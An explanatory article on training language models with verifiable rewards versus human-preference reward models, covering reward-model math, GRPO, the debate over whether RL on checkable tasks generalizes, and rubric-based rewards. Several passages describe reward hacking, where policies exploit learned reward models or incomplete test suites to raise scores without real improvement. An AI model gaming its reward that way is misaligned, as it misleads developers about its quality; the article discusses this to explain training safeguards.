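# Reinforcement learning from checkable answers and from human preferences: cost, fragility and transfer in subjective domains

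## Two ways to reward a language model: checked answers and learned preferences

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to Jeb Bush, an executive order and a description of the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model given further training at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote two sentences about Bush's presidency and stopped.

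Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. Its simplest part is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Most current recipes then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses, each response is scored, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score has two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second model trained on people's judgments of which response is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as comparing the response with a known answer or running software tests.

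Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and code. But many of the things people want from a model, such as good prose, tact and sound moral judgment, have no answer key, and researchers disagree about how to train for them. Some expect training on checkable problems to produce general ability that carries over. Others want to break quality down into criteria a machine can check. Others think models have to learn it from human preferences, and some object to putting a single score on contested moral questions at all. These positions all rest on claims about how the two kinds of reward work, so this section explains that first.

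### How a reward changes a model

In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment that its actions change. Lambert's example is a thermostat that switches a heater on and off and earns a reward whenever the room is close to the target temperature. The usual setup for language models is simpler. The prompt is the situation, the complete response is one action, and the reward is a single number for that response. The response does not determine which prompt comes next.

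The model in training is the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. One round of training draws a batch of prompts from a dataset and samples one or more responses to each from the policy. Each sampled response is a rollout. A reward function scores the rollouts, and an optimizer then shifts the model's parameters to make the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so. The next round uses fresh rollouts from the changed policy. In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, the optimizer follows an estimate of

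$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The first factor, the advantage $A$, is the reward minus a baseline, which is roughly the reward that the policy could expect on that prompt. A baseline is useful because the same raw reward can be higher than expected on a hard prompt and lower than expected on an easy one. The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response $y$ more probable. The advantage scales this move, so a positive advantage raises the probability of the response, a negative one lowers it, and if the advantage is zero, the response has no effect.

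Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to write good responses, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score them, so it can in principle take a model past the level of the people who supply the examples. But the policy learns only from responses it produces, so an excellent answer that never appears among the rollouts is never rewarded.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes as widely used for fine-tuning language models, estimates the advantage by training an additional network to predict the reward and using the prediction as the baseline. PPO also limits the size of each step. Once a token becomes a set fraction (commonly 20%) more or less probable than it was when the rollout was sampled, PPO stops pushing its probability further in that direction.

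### RLHF: fitting a reward to human comparisons

OpenAI published the classic RLHF recipe in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, on about 10,000 examples in Lambert's summary, so that the model answers questions at all. Developers then collect comparisons on a larger set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), fit a reward model to those comparisons, and train the policy against the reward model on another set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT).

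**Collecting comparisons.** An annotator reads a prompt and two or more responses to it, then marks which is better, often on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better". Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The responses should come from the model in training or a closely related model, since the reward model will later have to judge similar text. Lambert notes that the preferred response may be wrong. If both responses are wrong, the annotator is only marking which is less bad.

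**The Bradley–Terry model.** To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard assumption comes from a statistical model known as Bradley–Terry. It supposes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

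When two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of winning if the scores differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no threshold above which a response is good enough. A reward model can rank two poor essays with confidence without indicating that both are poor.

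**Fitting the reward model.** The reward model is itself a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. Training adjusts it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For each comparison, with $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, it minimizes the loss

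$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function that appears on the right of the previous formula. The loss is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally. It falls to 0.31 when the chosen response is one point ahead, and rises to 1.31 when the chosen response is one point behind, so confident mistakes cost the most. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data, to keep the reward model from memorizing it.

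**Maximizing the reward, with a brake.** The last step trains the policy to score well, while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from it. To compute it, one samples responses from the current policy and averages the natural logarithm of how many times as probable each response is as it was under the reference model. A response that is now ten times as probable contributes about 2.3 to that average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

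The penalty is there because the reward model is a proxy. It learned from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in that set. A policy trained to raise the score will drift towards such text unless constrained. This is one route to reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in quality. Lambert lists the symptoms of a run that has gone wrong: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and fluent mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers.

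The objective has an exact solution, and it is instructive. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by one point, the ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ favors the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1. That is 73%, the same rate at which judges prefer it under the Bradley–Terry model. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is about 22,000 to 1, so a moderate majority among judges becomes a model that almost always produces the preferred response. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal policy, but they move toward it. Whether this does harm depends on why 27% of judgments favored the other response.

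Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same relation to avoid training a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with both measured against the reference model. DPO is much simpler to run than full RLHF and takes much less compute, but in its standard form it learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, not from new responses the policy generates during training.

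### RLVR: checking the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a check of the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute's models, named the method and introduced it as a final stage after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Lambert, who worked on the project, recalls that the team first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because many tasks have a reliable test but no single true answer, as when many different programs pass the same tests.

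Each training prompt comes with a reference answer or a test suite. For a mathematics problem, the prompt typically includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box. A short program finds the box, compares its contents with the reference answer, and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to sum all prime numbers below 20, and any response with 77 in the box earns a 1. For code, the checker runs the model's program on known cases. A Fibonacci function, for example, must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 only if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

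The verifier checks whether an answer is correct. It is often a few lines of code, but it can be a model, such as a small one that judges whether "one half" and "0.5" are the same answer. In the simple scheme, the verifier checks only the final answer, not the reasoning that leads to it.

A 0/1 reward is a crude signal, and developers need a baseline to make it useful. The most common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. PPO's extra network takes up memory and is hard to train well. GRPO drops it and samples a group of responses to the same prompt, then uses the group's average reward as the baseline. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the version for checked answers, in which the advantage of response $i$ is

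$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

where each reward $R_i$ is 1 or 0, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If the policy samples eight answers to a problem and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update strongly raises the probability of each correct answer and more gently lowers that of each wrong one. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update reinforces detours in a correct answer as much as useful steps. Over many problems, the effect on detours should cancel out, because they appear in wrong answers too.

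The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the signal depends on difficulty:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

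When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with less than 4% of groups of 64. Developers respond by sampling larger groups and by choosing problems of suitable difficulty. According to Lambert, many teams test each problem in advance, for example with 16 samples, and keep only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Some also discard groups whose rewards are all the same during training.

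Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division gives a lone success in eight attempts more than two and a half times the weight of each success when four of the eight succeed. Critics regard the extra weight on very hard and very easy problems as a bias and leave the division out. Lambert notes that leaving it out gives less weight to a rare success on a hard problem, which may be the most valuable thing in the batch.

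RLVR runs also often drop the KL penalty. As training runs grew longer, many teams found that the penalty restricted the policy too much, and they judged a correctness check harder to exploit than a learned score. Correctness checks have their own failures, but there is less reason for the penalty when the reward does not come from a model with gaps in its training data.

Either kind of reward can be used with different algorithms. GRPO works with scores from a reward model, and PPO works with a verifier; the Tülu 3 team used PPO for its RLVR stage. Developers also usually combine the two rewards. Tülu 3 went through supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 mainly with large-scale RLVR, and finished with a stage that mixed verifiable rewards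 on reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. The practical dispute is over how much training should rely on each reward, and on which tasks.

### Checkable, expert and contested targets

The term "subjective" covers two situations that call for different treatment, so the common division of tasks into verifiable and subjective is too coarse.

A program can check the results of some tasks, such as summing the primes below 20, writing code that passes a test suite, or staying within a 100-word limit. More tasks become checkable as people write new checkers, but whether a program can check a particular task still has a yes-or-no answer at any given time.

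For other targets, no program can decide which answer is better, but experts largely agree. Lambert's example of a typical RLHF prompt is a request to explain opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when making a choice. No reference text exists to match the response against, yet most economists would pick an accurate, clear explanation over a muddled one. When annotators disagree on a target like this, much of the disagreement is error caused by haste, fatigue, or too little knowledge of the subject. Better annotators, or more of them, bring the average closer to the right judgment.

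On other targets, such as whether assisted dying should be legal, informed people would still disagree after hearing all the evidence. Many of these questions are normative, meaning that they concern what people ought to do or value. The average judgment on them depends mainly on who is on the panel. A different panel, equally careful and well informed, could produce a different average, and collecting more judgments from the same population would only give a more precise estimate of that population's average view.

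The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish these last two situations. A 73% preference for response A may mean that every annotator leaned slightly towards A and sometimes chose B by mistake, or that 73% of annotators firmly preferred A and 27% firmly preferred B. Both produce the same one-point difference in score, so training pushes the policy towards A either way. Lambert makes the related point that low agreement between annotators can hide real differences in their circumstances, which the model then averages away. Pushing the policy towards the majority's choice is desirable for the explanation of opportunity cost, but for assisted dying it amounts to taking a side, possibly without anyone having decided to do so.

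A single request can involve all three. Someone who asks a model about assisted dying may want to know what the law is in their country, which can be checked against the statute. They may be ill or grieving, and experienced clinicians would largely agree on which of two answers was kinder and clearer. They may also ask whether assisted dying is right. Other cases are borderline. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from GPT-4o, and asks which is better. Practiced readers might agree that a particular line has a clumsy rhythm and still disagree about which poem they prefer.

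The type of task does not determine the type of reward. A reward model can score answers to mathematics problems without access to the reference answers. For open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable responses and no reference answer, developers can create something like a check by writing a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which a model scores each response.

### The prompts and the reward are separate choices

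Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF models usually vary both the training tasks and the source of reward. The RLVR model is trained on mathematics problems with rewards from a verifier, while the RLHF model is trained on conversation with rewards from a reward model. If the RLHF model is better at conversation, the source of reward may be the cause, but so may the training on conversation.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training prompts (the "where") from the effect of the reward (the "what"). They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, and drew 5,000 prompts from each of three pools: competition mathematics, questions from many fields with known answers, and open-ended chat. They scored the mathematics answers with a rule-based verifier in one run and a reward model in another. They made the same comparison on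 the multi-field questions, using a small model as the verifier. Every run used PPO with the same number of prompts and no KL penalty, so a difference between two runs on the same prompts comes from the reward.

In their results on AlpacaEval 2, changing the training prompts raised the score more than changing the reward did. On this benchmark, a language model judges how often a system's answers to open-ended requests beat a baseline's. After an adjustment for length, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier won 29.9% of the time, the one trained on mathematics with a reward model won 34.3%, and the one trained on chat with a reward model won 61.2%. Switching from the verifier to the reward model therefore added about 4 points, and switching from mathematics to chat prompts added another 27. Comparing only the first and last models could mislead a reader into crediting the whole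 31-point gap to learned preferences.

That division is specific to mathematics prompts. On the multi-field questions, the same change of reward added nearly 13 points, from 35.1% to 47.8%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when prompts let responses differ in more than the final answer. In the qualities that a reader of general prose would care about, correct answers to a question about business or history can differ more than correct solutions to a competition problem.

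The experiment lacks one combination, chat prompts with a verifier, because those prompts have no reference answers for the rule-based check to compare responses with. The design therefore cannot isolate the effect of the reward on open-ended prompts, which is the case most at issue.

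## The view that training on checkable tasks is the best route to general ability

One response to the missing check on open-ended work is to do without it: train the model hard on tasks that a program can check, and expect the ability to carry over. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, describes this as the big research bet of the AI labs. The hope is that a model trained on millions of verifiable tasks, in thousands of varied environments, will pick up general skills, such as making progress on a vague project for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. (An environment is a task together with the files, tools and automatic check that a model needs to practice it.)

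This view combines two claims. The first is that reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the result, and the second is that what a model learns on those tasks improves its work on other kinds of tasks. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### Why a correctness check is a good training signal

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of answers. To train R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, DeepSeek scored 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, over 10,400 steps (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). That comes to about 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of tokens long. Employing people to read them all would have been impractical, but a program can compare final answers with an answer key at almost no cost.

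A check also gives the same answer the same score throughout training, whereas annotators disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Because the score depends only on the result, a policy gains nothing by sounding more confident or more flattering. Any method that reaches the right answer earns the reward, including methods no annotator would have thought to demonstrate. DeepSeek's researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

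The answer key to a mathematics problem stays accurate however many attempts the policy makes, but a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's output drifts from the text the model was trained on. This difference matters most in long runs. Once the drift is too large, developers have to stop training, or collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. DeepSeek's team kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale runs. It did use preference rewards for general requests in the last stage of R1's training, but only for the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. Policies can exploit correctness checks too, for example when a test suite misses errors.

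### Wei's argument from ease of verification

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from these advantages to a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Many tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to fill in but moments to check. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, are about equally hard to solve and to verify. Others are harder to verify. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

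People can make a task more verifiable by preparing for it. Someone who writes an answer key or a thorough test suite does the hard work once, and every later check is easy. Wei lists five conditions, and competition mathematics and short programs meet them well:

| Wei's condition | Competition mathematics | Short programs with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | The problem has one correct value, however the solver writes it | The program must produce the specified outputs |
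| Checking takes seconds | A script compares the final answer with the key | The tests run in seconds |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Comparisons run in parallel | Each program runs in its own copy of the test setup |
| The check tracks real quality closely | A lucky guess is possible but rare on hard problems | It does if the tests cover enough cases |
| Solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed | One answer is right or wrong, but averaging over many problems gives a graded score | The same averaging works, and so does the share of tests passed |

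Wei argues that when a task meets these conditions, a developer can update the model often, and each update carries a lot of information about what worked.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, as Wei also notes, hard-to-verify benchmarks are unlikely to become popular, so there are few to compare with the solved ones. DeepSeek's results on two kinds of coding task, both of which have tests, offer a better comparison. R1 reached the 96th percentile of human competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. On software engineering tasks, slow evaluations held up training, so the team did not apply reinforcement learning at large scale, and R1 showed no great improvement over DeepSeek's earlier model V3. The difference fits Wei's condition that checks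 be fast, although repairing a large codebase also differs from solving a contest problem in other ways.

### From Tülu 3 to the Riemann hypothesis

RLVR started as a modest addition to existing training methods. Earlier researchers had trained models against answer checks to improve their mathematics. The Tülu 3 team, who named the method in November 2024, made it a stage in training a general-purpose assistant. *Tulu 3* lists 29,946 prompts for this stage (Lambert's later summary gives a lower figure of about 10,000). Half were mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could check. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned 0.

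The gains were mostly on the tasks the team trained for. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over the whole test suite rose from 64.4 to 64.8. Some runs scored as high as 89.4% on the word problems, but those models tended to do worse on other tests. The verifiable reward worked better alone than when the team added a reward model's scores to it.

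DeepSeek used the same idea on a much larger scale. It trained R1-Zero from a base model, rewarding it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. Its responses grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had shown it how to reason at length. The researchers concluded that the key to such abilities was hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation. They also gave pretraining part of the credit, because the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning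 to select from.

By the end of 2025, RLVR had become what the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). In 2026, models proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. An answer key is useful only for problems that somebody has already solved, but a proof assistant such as Lean can reliably check a model's proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. A proof in Lean is computer code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms, so the check covers the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

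On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to any point can stray from a simple estimate. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. People still had to judge whether the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, but experts had vetted that statement beforehand. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files that also finished on November 21 without errors.

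Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which states that certain polynomials cannot be computed efficiently. The releases came about four hours apart and both included formal proofs, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

These results show how far AI has come in a field with excellent checks, but not how much of the progress is due to RLVR, since models also learn from pretraining and other post-training. Even in mathematics, a proof checker measures only part of what people want. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is easy to follow. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for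 themselves, which will probably take years. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by its second draft and was still unfinished.

### The claim that reasoning spreads

Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger on tasks that are easy to verify, so his law does not predict general ability. For training on checkable tasks to produce general ability, it also has to close the gap on tasks that are hard to verify.

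In a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that training on checkable tasks will lead to general ability. He compares reinforcement learning today with pretraining in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of text, mostly fiction as Amodei recalls, and improvements on that text did not carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Amodei sees reinforcement learning on the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. In his view, developers build many environments to reach the point where the model generalizes, so they do not need to cover every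 skill.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He is still unsure about work such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If generalization fell short, he would expect models to master all verifiable tasks and many others, but not every task. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, largely accepts this, but says that models often do well outside the tasks they trained on, though less well than on those tasks. It adds that more work is verifiable than people assume, because many tasks that lack a check have parts that can be checked.

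The comparison with GPT-2 is weak in one respect, because the web pages GPT-2 learned from included most of the kinds of text people later wanted from it, such as stories and advice. Every RLVR environment needs a check, so adding more environments still leaves out tasks without one. Amodei also considers the more subjective rewards of RLHF worth scaling up, and does not propose relying on checks alone.

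For RLVR to improve a model's essays, for example, training would have to build habits that are not specific to mathematics or code, such as breaking a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and starting again. The model would then have to use these habits on prompts that look nothing like a contest problem. The essays would also have to be weak because the model lacked these habits. If they are weak because the model cannot tell when a sentence is dull, better planning will not fix them.

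The model would also need a way to judge its own drafts. It can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but no such test exists for a paragraph, so it would have to rely on a sense of quality acquired in pretraining or from human preferences. If that sense came from preferences, the improvement would be partly due to them. Finally, RLVR is the best route only if it improves essays more than the same effort spent training on essays would. When Yin and colleagues compared small models on chat, training on mathematics produced far worse results than training on chat.

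DeepSeek's own results are consistent with this. During a training stage that focused on reasoning, R1's accuracy on the 2024 mathematics examination rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 50.1% to 55.8%. On Arena-Hard, another test in which a language model judges open-ended answers, its score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the effect of reasoning training on such benchmarks as limited. The final stage, which added general prompts and preference rewards, raised the AlpacaEval win rate much more, from 62.1% to 87.6%. Some of that gain may reflect a close match between the reward and the test, because DeepSeek built its preference data by having a language model compare answers in the Arena-Hard format. The team also says that it is hard to construct a dependable reward for writing.

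### Practice also has to be repeatable

Patel accepts that RLVR works, but argues that a reliable check is not enough. Using a computer through its screen, as a person does, is easy to verify, for example by checking whether the right item is in the shopping basket. Yet as of June 2026, Patel writes, models had improved at it much more slowly than at mathematics and code. Two causes are a shortage of good training data that includes images and the heavy processing that video requires, since an hour of it takes up about a million tokens of a model's context. The cause Patel considers underrated is that computer use is hard to "grind", meaning to attempt many times in parallel from the same starting point.

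For a coding task, a developer can make a thousand identical copies of a software project and run a separate agent in each. But if a thousand agents tried the same checkout on Amazon's website, Amazon would detect and block them. This is a serious handicap for current training methods. GRPO, for example, compares several attempts, and the comparison is informative only if they all start from the same state.

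Karpathy's *Verifiability* had set out much the same requirement in November 2025, saying that a model can practice a task if the environment can be reset, allows many attempts, and rewards each one automatically. Wei's five conditions, by contrast, all concern how well people or programs can judge a finished solution. An online purchase can meet most of those conditions and still be hard to practice.

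In computer use, developers can get around the problem by building copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications for models to practice on. Patel describes this work as slow and labor-intensive, but expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies themselves. Other activities can't be copied this way. A company takes years to succeed or fail, a trial happens once, and nobody can rerun an election to find out which speech won it. People can learn from this kind of experience because they need few examples, whereas Patel estimates that models in training need about a million times as many.

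A model learning to write can produce a thousand drafts of the same essay in parallel, all from the same starting point, but it has no trustworthy way to score them. Better simulators would therefore help with computer use but do little for writing.

Defenders of this approach answer that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so training can be inefficient if the finished model learns quickly from what it reads during a task. Patel considers it an open empirical question whether RLVR generalizes that far, and he sees a warning in Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. The remark is weak evidence because it was about how much text a model can handle, and Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into it.

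Patel proposes using RLVR to make models competent enough for real jobs, then letting them learn from doing those jobs. In Patel's sketch of late 2027, a model works alongside someone for a week, and that person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the developer trains what the model learned that week into its parameters. The model could then improve at work that no program can check, but what it keeps would depend on a human preference.

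## The view that subjective quality can be turned into checkable criteria

In Patel's sketch, a person still has to approve the result. Other researchers want to keep RLVR's training loop but replace the answer key, usually with a list of written criteria, so that it also works for medical advice or fiction. Although no program can decide whether a reply to a worried patient is good, a language model can plausibly judge whether it names the symptoms that call for an ambulance and asks how long the pain has lasted. Adding up enough of these judgments gives a score to train on.

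The main argument for this view is that judging is easier than writing, for models as well as for people. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested this with small Qwen3 models in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared them in pairs and picked a winner. GPT-5.2 preferred the winners to stories the model had written in a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of candidate stories and was larger for the bigger model. If a model can recognize the better of its own stories, its choices can serve as a reward for writing better ones.

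A developer can also read a rubric and correct a bad item, whereas a conventional reward model returns a number without reasons.

Checkable criteria work only if they capture most of what makes a response good, since an essay can satisfy every item on a list and still be dull. The model must also apply them accurately. Both conditions are harder to meet the further a task is from mathematics.

### Comparing free-form answers with a reference

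The smallest change is to keep the answer key but replace the program that checks answers against it. Many exam questions have a correct answer that simple matching rules miss because it can be worded in different ways. In the exam data that Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected for *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, matching rules could handle about 60% of the mathematics problems and 45% of the questions from other subjects, such as medicine, law and economics.

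Their verifier is a language model that takes the question, the last step of the response and a reference answer, and outputs match or no match. The reward is either that verdict, scored as 1 or 0, or a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the verifier's confidence. The team trained a verifier with 7 billion parameters on 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times larger, without human labels.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, compares this verifier with a rule that checks whether the response contains the reference text. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 15.0% of the multi-subject test questions correctly before training.

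| Training examples | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy with the model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| 60,000 | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 80,000 | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| 100,000 | 16.9% | 35.0% |

With the rule, more data made the policy worse, and by 100,000 examples it had lost most of its early gain. A likely reason is that the rule rejects correct paraphrases and accepts responses that include the correct phrase among incorrect ones, so longer training gives the policy more chances to learn from these grading errors.

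The same large model was used to train the verifier and to grade the test, which favors the policy trained with that verifier. As evidence that such grading is sound, the paper's first version reported close agreement between the large model and GPT-4o, another language model. The 2026 version adds that strong models agree closely with human evaluators when given a reference answer.

Another method, *RLPR* (2025), needs no separate verifier. Its reward is the probability that the policy itself assigns to the reference answer, so reasoning that makes that answer more likely gets a higher reward.

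These methods extend RLVR well beyond mathematics and code, but they still require a written correct answer to every question, so they do not help with a request for a short story.

### Scoring a response against a rubric

A rubric can score a response even when no single answer is right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward in GRPO training. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, a language model decides whether the response meets each of $k$ criteria. The verdict $c_j$ is 1 if it meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The reward is

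$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Suppose a rubric has three things to include, with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one fault to avoid, with weight 4. The rubric words the fault positively, for example as "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earns the 4 points by avoiding it. A response that meets the first and third criteria and avoids the fault scores

$$\frac{5+2+4}{5+3+2+4}=\frac{11}{14}\approx 0.79$$

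The same response scores 7/14, or 0.5, if it has the fault. RLVR's correctness check is a rubric with one criterion.

The policy learns from the weighted sum of the verdicts, which does not show which criteria a response met. In this example, a response that meets only the criterion with weight 5 gets the same reward as one that meets only the other two, with weights 3 and 2. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but the score is harder to trace back to particular criteria.

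Experts can write rubrics by hand, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 clinical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues needed training rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, so they had GPT-4o and o3-mini write them. The models received a reference answer with each question. Their criteria had to reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality and common mistakes, and make sense without outside information. To show how much each criterion mattered, the models labeled it essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers turned these labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each.

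One question in the medical set is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis. The rubric's essential criteria are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. A less important criterion is explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. A judge can check all of these almost as easily as the answer to a mathematics problem.

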